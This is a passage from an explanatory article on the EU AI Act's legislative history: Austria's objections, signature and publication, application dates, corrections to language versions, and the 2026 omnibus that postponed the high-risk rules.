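In its February statement, the European Commission assured governments that they could adopt stricter laws or additional safeguards for all four technologies. The Act expressly allows this for real-time and later identification. The case is weaker for emotion recognition and categorisation, where the Commission seems to have relied on what is now Article 26(3). Under that article, the duties of those who use high-risk systems do not affect their other duties under national law. If a company challenged a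 stricter national law, a court would interpret the article, and after *Antonissen* the Commission's assurance would not help the government much.

In 2026, the EU extended the list of banned practices through the omnibus, which prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The extension responds to the spread of "nudification" apps, not to Austria's concerns about biometrics.

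### Austria on regulatory sandboxes

Austria argued that the Act's rules for regulatory sandboxes conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting where a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

One conflict concerns fines. Under Article 57(12), a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not have to pay administrative fines for breaching the AI Act. The exemption also covers breaches of other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. A data-protection authority that helps run a sandbox may therefore lose its power to fine a participant. Austria pointed out that Article 83 of the GDPR has no such exemption, and that Article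 52 guarantees data-protection authorities complete independence.

The conditions make the exemption narrower than Austria's wording suggests, but they do not remove the conflict. Under Article 2(7), which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from Articles 10(5) and 59. A data-protection authority could argue that it keeps its power to fine because Article 57(12) is not among these exceptions, and a company could reply that Article 57(12) explicitly rules out fines.

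Austria's other complaint was about Article 59(1), which gives companies in sandboxes the legal ground they normally need to reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. Austria called this a "blanket, indiscriminate and horizontal authorisation". It argued that people could not foresee such reuse, and that the article neither limits the amount of data nor treats sensitive categories, such as health or religion, differently.

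"Blanket" is too strong. The European Union's *Article 59 Further processing of personal data for developing certain AI systems* (2024) lets a company reuse the data only to develop, train and test certain systems in the sandbox, and only if it meets every condition on a list. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a named area such as public health. The company must also need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough. This last condition is a form of data minimisation, the GDPR principle that Austria said the article "completely disregards". Austria has a stronger case on sensitive data, for which Article 59(1) has no separate rule, and on foreseeability, since a patient can hardly guess which future AI project will use an old scan.

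Since then the EU has moved further from Austria's position. The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the amended version of the article, allows the AI Office to set up its own EU-level sandbox. The omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which the original Act allowed only for providers of high-risk systems. The lawmakers kept strict conditions on this, but they widened the exceptions for sensitive data when Austria wanted them narrower.

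### Austria on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk. Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses to the list without a new law, but only within those eight areas. Austria gave connected products and virtual assistants as examples of what this leaves out. If a home assistant turned out to be dangerous to consumers, the Commission could not add it unless its use fell into an existing area.

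The Act does not really answer this objection. Some connected products do count as high-risk, but through the product-safety laws, as Austria conceded in 2022. Austria also proposed a further area that year, covering use by vulnerable groups or in situations that put fundamental rights at risk, but the negotiators did not adopt it. Creating a new area takes an amendment that Parliament and the Council both approve. The Act as published in 2024 requires the Commission to report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas.

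## Signature, publication and entry into force

The ministers' vote of 21 May ended the legislative procedure, but the AI Act did not yet bind anyone. Under Article 297 TFEU, the Presidents of the Parliament and the Council must first sign a law passed this way, and the EU must then publish it in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date specified in its text or, if there is none, on the twentieth day after publication.

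### The signatures of 13 June

Roberta Metsola, the President of Parliament, and Mathieu Michel, for the Council, signed the Act on 13 June 2024. Michel signed as "President" because Belgium still held the Council's presidency. The published text gives his name only as "M. Michel", so readers can easily confuse the Council with the European Council, whose president at the time was Mathieu's brother Charles. Charles Michel had no part in signing the Act.

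The Regulation bears the date it was signed, not the date ministers voted on it. According to a footnote in the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2024), the institutions treat a law passed jointly by Parliament and the Council as adopted only once the Presidents and Secretaries-General of both have signed it. For example, the summary lists two directives on equality bodies that ministers adopted on 7 May 2024. The one the Council passed alone bears that date, but the one it passed jointly with Parliament is dated 14 May.

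The footnote does not quite match the minutes of 21 May, in which the Council recorded that it adopted the AI Act that day. *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the Act's file in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, also labels the ministers' approval "adoption of the legislative act". The Council notes in the summary that only its minutes are authentic. It is therefore correct to write that the Council adopted the Act on 21 May, but the Regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

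### How to read the number and the reference

In "Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", 2024 is the year and 1689 is a running number that regulations share with directives and decisions. The numbers do not follow the order of publication. The electricity-market directive that the ministers approved at the same meeting has a higher number, 2024/1711, but was published 16 days before the AI Act. Older laws put the running number first. Both styles appear in the AI Act's full title because it lists the laws the Act amends, including Regulation (EU) No 167/2013.

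EUR-Lex gives the AI Act's Official Journal reference as "OJ L, 2024/1689, 12.7.2024", where "L" is the series for legislation and the date is that of publication. The reference has no issue or page number because the Journal has published each act separately since autumn 2023. Before then, an issue could contain several acts, and references included both numbers, as in "OJ L 165, 29.6.2023, p. 1" for the 2023 machinery regulation.

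### Seventy-two days from vote to law

Under Article 113, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, which is also the Treaty's default. It was published on 12 July 2024, so it entered into force on 1 August, 72 days after the ministers' vote on 21 May. The Presidents had signed it 23 days after the vote, and publication followed 29 days later.

The Act was published and entered into force later than expected. In its press release of 21 May, the Council announced publication "in the coming days", and forecasts that spring put entry into force in June. To enter into force that month, the Act would have had to be published by 10 June, three days before the Presidents signed it.

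Neither the Council's summary nor the EUR-Lex file gives a reason for the delay. Two gas and hydrogen laws adopted at the same meeting, also signed on 13 June, did not appear until 15 July. By contrast, ten asylum and migration laws that the ministers adopted on 14 May bear that date and appeared on 22 May. The AI Act's length, about 140 pages in each of 24 languages, may have slowed it down, but this is a guess.

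The delay also pushed back the Act's deadlines, because the negotiators had counted them in months from entry into force. The bans, for example, were due to apply after six months, as the European Parliament notes. If the Act had entered into force in June, they would have applied from December 2024 instead of February 2025.

### In force but not yet applicable

On 1 August 2024 the AI Act became part of EU law, and the Commission's power to adopt certain supplementary rules began to run. Companies, however, have to follow a rule only from its date of application. Article 113 originally set four such dates, which EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists separately from the date of entry into force:

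- **2 February 2025:** the definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, and the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models, the rules on supervisory bodies and most of the rules on penalties.
- **2 August 2026:** everything without a date of its own, including the transparency duties, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.
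- **2 August 2027:** the high-risk rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

Even the EU institutions confuse entry into force with application. The Council's timeline correctly gives 1 August 2024 as the date the Act entered into force, but then states that most of its rules "came into force" on 2 August 2026. The Council's press release of 29 June 2026 also describes the high-risk rules as "due to enter into force" that August. In the press, Pisonero Hernández writes in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the omnibus postpones the obligations' "entry into force". Readers could conclude that the Act was not law before August 2026, although its bans had by then bound companies for 18 months.

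Parliament's research service writes that the Act "already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028", although some older systems have until 2030 to comply.

### The time limit for a court challenge

Publication also started the period for challenging the Act. Under Article 263 TFEU, anyone with the right to sue has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a law. The courts' procedural rules add 14 days after publication and ten more to allow for distance, so the period ended in early October 2024.

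EUR-Lex lists the Act as in force, so no court has annulled it, but the listing would not show whether anyone had sued and lost. A successful challenge was always unlikely. All 27 governments had voted for the Act, though they could still have sued, and a private company would have had to show that this general law concerned it individually. A company can still dispute the Act's validity before a national court, which can refer the question to the European Court of Justice.

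### Corrections after publication

The published text still contained mistakes, despite the corrigendum of April 2024. The Council's legal service has since sent governments three sets of corrections, with eight days to comment on each. It classified all the mistakes as "obvious errors" in particular language versions. None of the corrections affects the English text or reopens a political decision, but several change what the law appears to require in one language.

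The first set, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) of 17 September, covers Spanish, German, French, Irish, Lithuanian, Hungarian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish. The most serious mistake was in German. The definition of biometric categorisation systems in Article 3(40) excludes software that categorises people only as a side function of another commercial service and only where strictly necessary for technical reasons. The German version lacked *nicht* ("not"), so the definition covered only the systems it should have excluded. The corrected sentence is still awkward, because the new *nicht* grammatically negates only the first of the two conditions.

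The German text also used the wrong term in Article 111(2), on high-risk systems already on the market. It used *Betreiber*, the German term for those who use a system professionally, where the English text has "operators", which also includes providers. The correction replaces *Betreiber* with *Akteure*.

The Swedish definition of a provider included anyone who "has" an AI system, rather than has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The Slovenian version of Article 17 omitted design procedures for high-risk systems from the required quality management and referred to development and quality assurance instead. The Slovak and Swedish corrections to Article 51(2) seem to restore the raised exponent in 10^25. Without it, the threshold for systemic risk reads as 1,025 operations, which any model exceeds almost immediately. Other changes concern terminology or grammar, such as a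 new Spanish word for "deepfake" and a stray French plural.

The second set, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) of 16 March, concerns only the Czech text. Article 19(1) of that text required "users" of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs, although the duty belongs to providers. A third note, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) of 17 April, corrects numbering in the Spanish and Dutch texts. The Dutch Article 73, for instance, had two paragraphs numbered 11.

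All language versions are equally binding, so a court would have compared them and probably noticed that the German or Czech text differed from the others. Companies that read the law only in their own language were more likely to be misled.

### How the omnibus moved the high-risk dates

By late 2025, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules due in August 2026 were behind schedule, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026.

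Parliament's two lead committees approved the provisional agreement on the digital omnibus on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament followed on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs. Council note 11301/26 is the official record of the vote.

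Metsola and Thomas Byrne, for the new Irish presidency, signed the omnibus on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication. It entered into force 28 days after the ministers' vote, compared with 72 days for the AI Act. There was good reason to hurry, because without the omnibus the old high-risk dates would have taken effect six days later.

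The rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on this classification should have no practical effect until those dates either.

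Most other dates did not move. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the omnibus does not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content did get until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, if the system was on the market before 2 August. The Council's press release calls this a three-month grace period, but it is four months, as the recitals state. The press release also gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes, while the Council's timeline gives 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording, with additions in green and deletions in red.

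### The arguments over the delay

The European Union argues in the recitals that applying the high-risk rules without standards, guidance and functioning authorities would have raised costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Companies would have had to work out for themselves what counted as, for example, adequate accuracy or human oversight, and some might have had to redo the work once the standards arrived. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, were among those that welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

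Opponents on the left saw no need to reopen the Act. Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" but welcomed the new ban on "nudification" apps. Belgium supported the omnibus. In a statement for the minutes published by the Council of the EU, it regretted the later date for marking AI-generated content because deepfakes were already a serious problem.

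Other critics thought the omnibus did too little. The conservative ECR group abstained for that reason, and the liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification. One of these, Patriots for Europe, moved to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

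The lateness of the standards was a strong reason for a delay, but the delay does more harm than leaving people without protection for 16 months. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. The omnibus postponed that cut-off along with the rules. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 can therefore stay outside them indefinitely if its design does not change. The recitals extend this to later copies of the same model, so a provider needs to have sold only one copy before the deadline. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

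The new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit with product-safety laws. It told the Council it was "deeply concerned" about this deadline because rushing the work could make the guidelines less reliable. If the supporting documents are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

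### What applies in December 2026

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rules | Do they apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act, such as social scoring | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | Yes | 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Yes | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
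| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content | Yes | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Yes | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Not yet | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Not yet | 2 December 2027 |
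| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Not yet | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, under the machinery regulation | Not yet | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | Not yet | 2 August 2030 |
| Rules for older AI components of the EU's large IT systems, such as its border databases | Not yet | 31 December 2030 |
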